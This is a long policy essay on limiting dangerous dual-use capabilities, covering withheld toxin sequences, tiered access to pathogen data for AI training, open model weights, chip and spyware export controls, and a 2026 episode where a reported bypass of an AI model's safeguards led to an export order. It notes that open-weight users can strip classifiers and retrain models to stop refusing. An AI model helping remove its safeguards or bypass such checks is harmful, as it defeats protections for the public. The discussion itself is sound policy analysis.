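In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years. Scientists at California's public health department had found it while investigating a case of infant botulism. In mice, none of the available antitoxins worked against it. The scientists consulted the CDC, the FBI and other agencies, then published without the toxin's genetic sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that they would withhold it "until appropriate countermeasures were developed".

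This was a more promising secret than the H5N1 mutations. The scientists themselves proposed redacting a single sequence and said what would end the redaction. The bacterium came from a patient, so another laboratory couldn't easily obtain it without the Californians' help. Still, Branswell in *Scientific American* quotes Fouchier asking why they hadn't withheld the papers entirely until an antitoxin existed. A deputy editor of the journal that published the papers replied that other scientists needed to know about the toxin.

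The secrecy ended after 14 months, though not as planned. CDC scientists found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked, so nobody had to develop a new one. CIDRAP reports that scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the Californians had tested it with an older military antitoxin that was too weak. The CDC's finding needs some qualification, since *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that antitoxins are 20 to more than 500 times less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones.

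The CDC waited about two years to receive the bacterium that produced the unusual botulinum toxin, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). The argument for secrecy depended on the belief that no treatment worked against the toxin, but secrecy kept other laboratories from checking this.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, approved of the redaction but thought the Californians had been too slow to share. He argued that they could have given the sequence to other laboratories under a confidentiality agreement or left it with a neutral third party. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the bacterium again. Keim also suggested a fixed date for release. This would have been a useful addition, because the Californians' condition for release depended on work that outsiders could barely begin without their material.

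### Too late to choose well

In both cases the argument over publication began after the scientists had finished the work. Their colleagues already knew the results, and editors and reviewers would soon see them. Fouchier had also presented his at a conference. Holtcamp describes a finished manuscript as virtually impossible to contain. The advisory board agreed, and in March 2012 it urged officials to address such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to publish.

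Late review also leaves reviewers with poor options. Withholding the paper doesn't make a laboratory accident less likely, because the virus is still in the freezer. The scientists have spent years on the project and need a publication to show for it. A rival can still learn from a heavily cut paper that the experiment can succeed, which may be the most valuable information in it.

Journals are not well prepared to handle dual-use papers. Holtcamp cites a survey in which fewer than 8 per cent of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on them. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use".

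Earlier review can't entirely replace these decisions, because some results surprise researchers. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage, including when an experiment didn't go as planned. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its existing offices had enough expertise. The academy replied that those offices weren't independent because they were part of the government.

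### Five levels for pathogen data

Developers can now train AI models on published pathogen data, and those models may help attackers as well as vaccine designers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with access rules that get stricter at each higher level.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
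|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses only, on secure computers |
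| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural strains | Users screened in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The great majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. The rules would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Unlike most American rules on pathogen research, they would also cover privately funded scientists. An independent board would write the definitions, and scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

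For the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. A similar system might have met the need that the WHO group identified in 2012, when there was no way to share the H5N1 details only with flu laboratories. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, such as OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these systems have not yet handled large-scale AI training, which might need specially built computing clusters.

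There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left viruses out of the training data. But when other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it recovered some of the missing ability and became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. The researchers could do this because the data was already available, and the scheme would not restrict existing data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* makes the same point, that nobody can recall data from the open web.

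The upper levels also rest on the assumption that a model can't learn much about a virus's behaviour from genetic sequences alone, so they treat laboratory measurements that link genes to traits as especially dangerous. That assumption may turn out to be wrong. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if that approach works generally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly be able to rebuild withheld capabilities from published papers and open software.

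Even so, new laboratory data is better suited to withholding than the H5N1 papers were. It starts in one laboratory, is expensive to produce again, and would still be available to vetted vaccine researchers. The scheme could gain useful time if governments adopted it before laboratories published the most informative datasets and other countries did the same.

### Model weights

Some developers let anyone download and run a trained model's weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls these open weights. Once people have their own copies, the developer can no longer refuse their requests, close their accounts or switch the model off. Users can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability and issues a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one.

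The best open models are now months behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the models attackers can download and those the laboratories have may be wider.

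The gap between open and closed models is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, by about June 2027 people will be able to download a model roughly as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

GLM-5.3 is already good enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Keeping such fixes secret would suit this problem well, because few people need to see a fix before the update is ready, users need only the update itself, and the secret has to last only until the update arrives.

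Weights have to be kept secret for much longer, and secrecy fails as soon as one capable developer decides to publish. Suppose five companies can build a model with some dangerous skill, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all five do so is only about one in three.

### The case for open models

Closed models give a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, control over who can use a powerful technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with examples of people who don't depend on closed models and didn't have to ask permission for their work. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, which has little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Any hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic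 switched the model off in June 2026, but nobody could have switched off a model running on the hospital's own machines.

Open models can also help defenders who can't get into a programme for vetted users. A small bank can test its own software without sending the code to an AI company and without a classifier flagging the test as an attack. Attackers can use the models just as freely, so the benefit depends on whether the bank can fix its software before they can exploit it.

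Releasing model weights also lets outsiders scrutinize a model. Outsiders discovered how easily Evo 2's missing knowledge could be restored because they could download the model and try. The botulinum case shows how an alarming claim can persist when other laboratories can't test it. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can therefore study how these models behave but can't check everything that went into them. If they find something dangerous, the developer can't withdraw the copies already downloaded.

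Mozilla reports that by September 2026 Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open models. The argument about concentrated control is a good reason not to ban them all, but it doesn't follow that companies must publish every model as soon as they finish it. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, keeping it private would have done little to hinder attackers. By contrast, publishing the weights of Fable 5.2 that day would have permanently erased a three-month lead.

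## Controlling materials, exports and users

A company that keeps an AI model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model. Laboratories that hold dangerous viruses and firms that sell exploits face the same choice, and governments have often made it for them. A government can guard an ingredient that is hard to get, such as enriched uranium. It can require a licence before a product is sold or transferred, especially across a border. It can also vet the people who want access, for instance by checking a scientist's criminal record before a laboratory lets them work with anthrax.

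These controls all leave the capability at full strength for approved users, unlike a cap on power. In the earlier example of a software tool with 1,000 honest users and two attackers, shutting out one attacker was worthwhile even if up to 300 honest users also lost access. But access controls fail once people can make the technology themselves, steal it or buy it from a less careful seller.

### Uranium, DNA and chips

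Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore paid a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Knowledge was not the main obstacle even then, and it has spread further since.

The fuel for a nuclear bomb is much harder to get than the design. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, assumes that somebody might make a bomb from 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from 8 kg of plutonium. Producing either takes expensive plants that are difficult to hide. Fuel can't be copied, so a theft leaves the owner with less of it, whereas the owner of a bomb design may never find out that someone has copied it.

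Weighing plutonium cannot reveal every loss. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as scales.

Many scientists buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so these suppliers can help control access to dangerous pathogens even though biology has no ingredient as scarce as plutonium. In 2017, Canadian scientists revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is, and many of the largest have done so voluntarily since 2009.

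American law covers only part of the trade in synthetic genetic material. The government controls possession of the pathogens and toxins on its list of select agents, and the list includes such material if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that, for viruses, the list covers only whole genomes, not shorter dangerous sequences. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their test orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus. Voluntary screening also does little if a few suppliers don't take part, because a customer refused by one company can go to another.

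AI chips look more like uranium because people can't download them, few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But manufacturers sell the chips by the million for ordinary business, and a customer can use them from another continent without owning any.

The United States tried to close that gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Citing the risk that chips would end up elsewhere, BIS also added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia,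 Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned customers there. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring remote use into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

Under the rule, access counts as significant above 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would carry out about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work as one system, so a customer could still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators, although training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

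| Input | Can people copy it? | Ordinary demand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | No | A small number of reactors and other facilities | Governments that make their own |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, in living cells | Much of modern biology | Short sequences and suppliers that don't screen |
| AI chips | No | Most of the AI industry | Smuggling and remote use |

Chips are harder to control than nuclear material, which guards can protect at a few hundred sites. Chips are as easy to count as fuel rods, but an inspector would have to track millions of them through resellers and rental companies, and most would be used for harmless purposes.

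### The Select Agent rules

The United States has controlled the transfer of dangerous germs since the 1990s. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress worried about how easily people could obtain them. A 1996 law directed health officials to draw up a list of agents, set procedures for transferring them and require training. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere didn't have to register, so the government had no full list of who held which agents.

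In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress then extended the controls from transfers to possession and users. The USA PATRIOT Act, as the National Academies explain, bars any "restricted person" from possessing or receiving a listed agent. The category includes fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the US government says sponsor terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories to register their holdings and submit their staff to federal background checks.

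Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how this affected science in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers, authors and collaborations in research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the new laws, and compared them with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules don't cover. Their main finding was that research on select agents became about two to five times as expensive, judging by the number of papers per million dollars of funding, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism…*. *Pathogen Security* gives the underlying figures.

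| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, which the rules can't explain. If the same general rise affected all three subjects, something specific to select agents made anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times. Even those numbers probably overstate the burden of the rules, because Congress greatly increased biodefence funding after the anthrax letters. Some of that money must have gone on new buildings, or on projects that had not yet produced a paper when Dias and her colleagues counted.

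The field also grew after 2002, with more people publishing on Ebola and anthrax and more institutions working together. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but shrank in part of the anthrax research, and authors left the select agent field faster than before. The rules evidently didn't stop the research, but they probably made each result more expensive, including results that would help to treat the diseases.

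Nobody can count the attacks the rules have prevented, so it is hard to say whether they are worth the money. One discouraging sign is the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the sort of expert whom a licensing system approves. Ivins kept his access for years after the new background checks came in.

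### Spyware sellers and their customers

Writing an exploit takes mostly a computer and a skilled programmer, so a government can't control exploits by restricting materials. It can instead put pressure on the companies that sell finished tools and the agencies that buy them.

In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on its trade blacklist. American companies now needed a licence to supply them, and applications would face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software depend on each government licensing its own exporters, whereas blacklisting let Washington act against vendors in another country. But it only cut the firms off from American goods and technology, and foreign police forces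 could still buy their spyware.

In March 2023, President Biden tried to reduce demand for commercial spyware by restricting the US government's own use of it through the White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* stresses that the order is not a blanket ban. Agencies may not use a tool that poses a significant security risk to the government, or a significant risk that foreign governments will use it improperly, for example against Americans or to abuse human rights. Nor may they have a contractor use such a tool for them. A vendor that hopes to sell to American agencies, which are rich customers, therefore has a reason to turn down the worst of its other clients.

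The order's main test so far has been a contract with Paragon Solutions, whose Graphite spyware can break into a phone and read encrypted messages. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed the $2 million contract in 2024, and officials suspended it within weeks to check whether it complied with the order. In January 2025, WhatsApp said Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. ICE nonetheless revived the contract late that summer.

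Accounts differ on whether ICE used Paragon's spyware. Access Now, a digital rights group, reports that the agency told members of Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. Michigan Public (2026) reported in May that it was still unclear whether ICE had ever used the product from that contract. Access Now's account is more specific and probably right. The contract had ended by May. KETR (2026) quotes the Department of Homeland Security as denying any current relationship with Paragon, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign made spyware* cites a procurement notice that closed the contract on 20 January 2026. An order that depends on officials' own judgement of risk evidently allows one administration to pause a purchase and the next to go ahead with it.

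Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks about commercial hacking tools that includes companies and campaigners, in February 2024. The talks produced a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. More than 20 governments endorsed it, promising to control exports and keep their own use of the tools lawful. Israel, where NSO, Candiru and Paragon started, did not sign the opening declaration.

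Blacklists and codes also depend on identifying the parties to a sale, which is harder when a vendor changes its registered name, as Candiru has done several times. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy, since they connect buyers with sellers and their business is opaque. A vendor that no government would openly deal with may still sell to governments through them.

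American pressure has since become less consistent. American investors bought control of NSO in 2025, and that December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa, another spyware group. But in October 2025 an American judge ordered NSO to stop attacking WhatsApp's users. Sales don't seem to have collapsed, since commercial vendors led Google's count of attributed zero-days in 2025, four years after the first blacklisting. Vendors might have accounted for more zero-days without the restrictions, but it is hard to argue from those figures that the restrictions have worked.

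### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's control over who could use Anthropic's models in June 2026 was much quicker and blunter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders.

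Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

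The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, that they had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. In this account the bypassed model was Mythos, but Anthropic says it was Fable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the bypass could make a cyber weapon work.

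Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the official account of the decision to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about the models. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

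Anthropic objected on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence, that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It later tested other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But rivals and officials can easily check its claim, and the company says the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers.

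The official's reason was better. A temporary restriction makes sense if a model gives attackers something new and the government will use the delay to repair its systems. But in that case, vetted defenders should have kept access to Mythos 5, because they would have been doing some of the repairs.

The government seems to have accepted this. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted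 18 days.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. It also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

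### Whether using a model is an export

Export law suits things that people can carry away. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit it most clearly, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers of Fable 5 never received the weights. They sent questions over the internet to a model running on computers that Anthropic controlled. A rule limited to the weights would have affected few people other than the company's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been needed to fix the safeguards.

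The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national. BIS has also previously said that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access alone doesn't count. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export control, which Rozenshtein takes as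 a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

The government can argue that access to a model may eventually give away much of its technology, because a foreign company can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with finished software, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a program to something like its source code. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber weapon, are themselves controlled technology. That would support blocking those answers more than it would support banning every foreigner from using the model, even for harmless requests.

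On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the Fable order did not last long enough to force a court to answer these questions quickly.

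Nationality was also a poor way to sort users, because it would have let in an American criminal and kept out a British hospital's security team. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build AI models into their own software, so they would have to work out whether a foreign employee could reach the model through a sales system or a coding tool.

The order worked best as a threat. Ten days before, President Trump had signed an earlier order asking developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. That system was voluntary and, by design, involved no licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Developers who could otherwise lose a product overnight have good reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory.

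The threat is also hard to predict. The chip rule of November 2026 formally abolished a Biden-era category for controlling AI model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. Every developer can see what a published category covers, even if it isn't enforced. Private letters go only to single companies, so a rival with a similar model can't tell whether it will get one.

### What other countries do instead

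In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers and foreign governments to develop them. Past examples he lists include night vision equipment, satellites and encryption. After Congress put commercial satellites under the rules for weapons in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites without the American parts that those rules covered. Reinsch doesn't think loose controls are the answer either, because some exports will end up with hostile governments. He would rather the United States focused on innovating faster than on slowing its rivals. This is sensible advice about competition, but it leaves open what to do about a capability that is dangerous in anybody's hands.

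Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more bluntly that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home. The 18 days partly support their view, since foreign customers could use Kimi K2.7 or another model while they waited.

China's draft export controls of 16 October cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the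 listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would therefore not restrict remote use by foreigners, which the American order tried to stop. This approach is easier to enforce, because a company knows when it ships a model to a foreign data centre but may not know who is using one remotely. It is also reasonable for safety, since the developer keeps control of a model that foreigners use remotely.

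China's treatment of open models matters more. Its draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licences for other open-source exports. Because the best downloadable models are Chinese, Beijing could do more to keep the most dangerous ones from criminals by using its licences to hold back their weights than any American rule about Fable 5 could. If the simpler licences turn out to be a formality, a company will face stricter licensing for installing a restricted model in one foreign data centre than for releasing it to the public.

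### Verified users

AI companies also keep lists of approved users. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security workers who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with tasks such as looking for flaws in software. In April the company gave some of them a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse less, and said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic started its own Cyber Verification Program the same month.

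Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, and these programmes help tell them apart when a classifier can't. If the company knows that a user has worked on a bank's security team for ten years, it can answer that person and refuse a stranger who makes the same request. With better information about users, it can block more attackers for each honest person it turns away.

Proof of identity doesn't reveal what somebody intends, as the Ivins case suggests. Approved users can also lose control of their accounts. If a programme has 10,000 members and attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year, they will take over about ten a year. When a company builds the model into a product, the developer may have verified the company but know nothing about the product's users.

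The developer of a hosted AI model can monitor how it is used. If someone uses an accountant's login to attack a power company, the developer can notice and cut off access within minutes, whereas a laboratory that posts a virus to the wrong person has no comparable way to withdraw it. A hosted model is probably the easiest dangerous capability to take back, which is a good argument for vetting users strictly at the start and suspending them quickly if they misuse it. Vetting is hardest on people without a well-known employer, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, because they have the least evidence to show a verifier and often the most code to check.

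### How long such controls last

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Something that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. If the price is what keeps an attacker out, the time it takes for the attacker to afford the capability is

log(current cost ÷ attacker's budget) / log 13 years.

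A gang with $10,000 would have to wait a little under 22 months for a capability that costs $1 million today. A control that made the capability ten times as expensive would add about 11 months to that wait, while one that doubled the cost would add about three.

Individual rates vary widely around the average. Epoch AI gives the example of a test of doctoral-level science questions, on which the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold drop is far faster than the average of 13-fold a year. A benchmark is also easier than a real attack, where defenders may respond. But some attacks are already cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British government's hardest test network for a median of $168, so price would exclude hardly anyone who could use that model without its safeguards.

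The benefit of restricting a hacking model to verified users depends mainly on how long attackers must wait for an equally good model that nobody controls. Downloadable models have recently been six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a verified-user programme for a new model delays attackers by roughly half a year, or longer if the developers of open models also hold back. The delay would be shorter if someone stole the weights or a rival developer was careless with an equally capable model.

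DNA has become cheaper much more slowly. The price of a made-to-order gene fell roughly a hundredfold in the first two decades of this century. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of AI would fall that much in about 22 months. Officials who screen DNA orders have had time to notice gaps in their rules, though they have not always used it. Officials who control uranium have even more time, because better technology may make enrichment cheaper but doesn't reduce the amount of material that a given bomb design needs.

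Chip controls quickly become less effective, even though chips are scarce, because training a model of a given capability takes less computing power each year. At the low end of the estimates quoted earlier, the requirement falls threefold annually. To keep the same capability out of reach, BIS would have to cut its threshold from the equivalent of 760 H100s to about 250 after one year and 85 after two. At the high end, the threshold would have to fall to 13 after one year, and the rule would then cover the computer rooms of ordinary companies and universities worldwide.

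## The argument for building the danger in order to defend against it

Controls on materials, exports and users mostly buy time. Some people conclude that defenders should create dangerous capabilities themselves, so that they can prepare before anyone else has them. Flu researchers argue this about viruses, intelligence agencies about software flaws and AI companies about their models. The argument has five premises:

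1. Someone else, or nature, will produce the capability anyway.
2. Having it first lets defenders protect people.
3. The protection will be in place before the capability spreads.
4. No safer route would protect people as well.
5. The protection outweighs the risk of the work itself.

A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the capability appears anyway and causes a disaster. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the protection would prevent if it were ready, *t* the chance that it is ready in time, and *a* the share that the same effort would prevent by a safer route. The work itself adds a chance *q* of a similar disaster. It is worth doing if

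*p*(*ts* − *a*) > *q*.

Suppose a particular flu virus has a 10 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic in the next decade. Making a more dangerous version has an even chance of helping in time, in which case it would prevent 6 per cent of the deaths, or 3 per cent on average. Safer research would prevent 2 per cent. The dangerous work is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of such a pandemic over the decade. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident estimates, a single laboratory would add the full 0.1 points, while on Fouchier's figures it would add almost nothing. If there were no safer route, the limit would be 0.3 points.

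### What the ferret experiments gained

Another flu pandemic is almost certain, because flu viruses have caused at least four since 1918. It is much less certain that H5N1 will cause one, or that it will change in the way it did in the ferret experiments. H5N1 has infected people since 1997 without starting a pandemic. The 2009 pandemic came from a pig H1N1 virus that lacked the best-known genetic markers of adaptation to people.

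Supporters of the experiments claim that they improve surveillance and vaccines. In 2014, Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, several of whom worked at laboratories that help the World Health Organization choose flu vaccines, gave the example of H5N1 viruses from Cambodia. Some of these viruses had changes that earlier experiments had linked to spread between mammals, which helped persuade experts to prepare a seed virus from which manufacturers could start producing a vaccine. Having the seed ready could save several weeks in a pandemic.

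Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, argued against the experiments the same year in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They pointed out that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, so a list of mutations from one laboratory virus is an unreliable guide to the next natural virus. They also thought surveillance was too patchy and slow for such a list to be much use.

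They proposed studying individual flu proteins, comparing strains that have adapted to people with strains that have not, and working on vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu. They thought these approaches were safer and more likely to produce something health services could use.

Genetic markers are useful but limited warnings, as a 2024 case in the United States showed. Health officials found a marker of adaptation to mammals in H5N1 from a Texas dairy worker. This was a good reason to watch the virus closely, but the patient had little more than red eyes, and officials found no sign that anyone else had caught it. Scientists had known about the marker long before the 2011 ferret experiments.

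Virologists replied to Lipsitch and Galvani that studying a protein in a dish can't show whether a whole virus will spread through the air between animals. They were right, and before 2011 nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread this way. But the first experiments largely answered that question, so scientists would probably learn less from repeating them with another strain, at much the same risk.

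Safer methods have also improved. In 2024, Jesse Bloom's laboratory and its collaborators measured the effects of nearly every possible single mutation in the H5 surface protein. They used harmless stand-in viruses that can infect a cell once but can't spread further. These tests cover far more mutations than a ferret experiment could, but they don't show whether a virus would spread between people.

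Gryphon Scientific's 2016 assessment for NIH weighed benefits as well as risks and separated kinds of gain-of-function research that the public debate tended to lump together. Making vaccine strains grow faster, so that factories can produce more doses, had clear benefits and few good substitutes in the short term. Adapting coronaviruses to mice to test treatments did too. Making flu more transmissible could help officials decide which natural strains to worry about, but the benefit depended on better surveillance and better ways to predict a virus's behavior from its genes.

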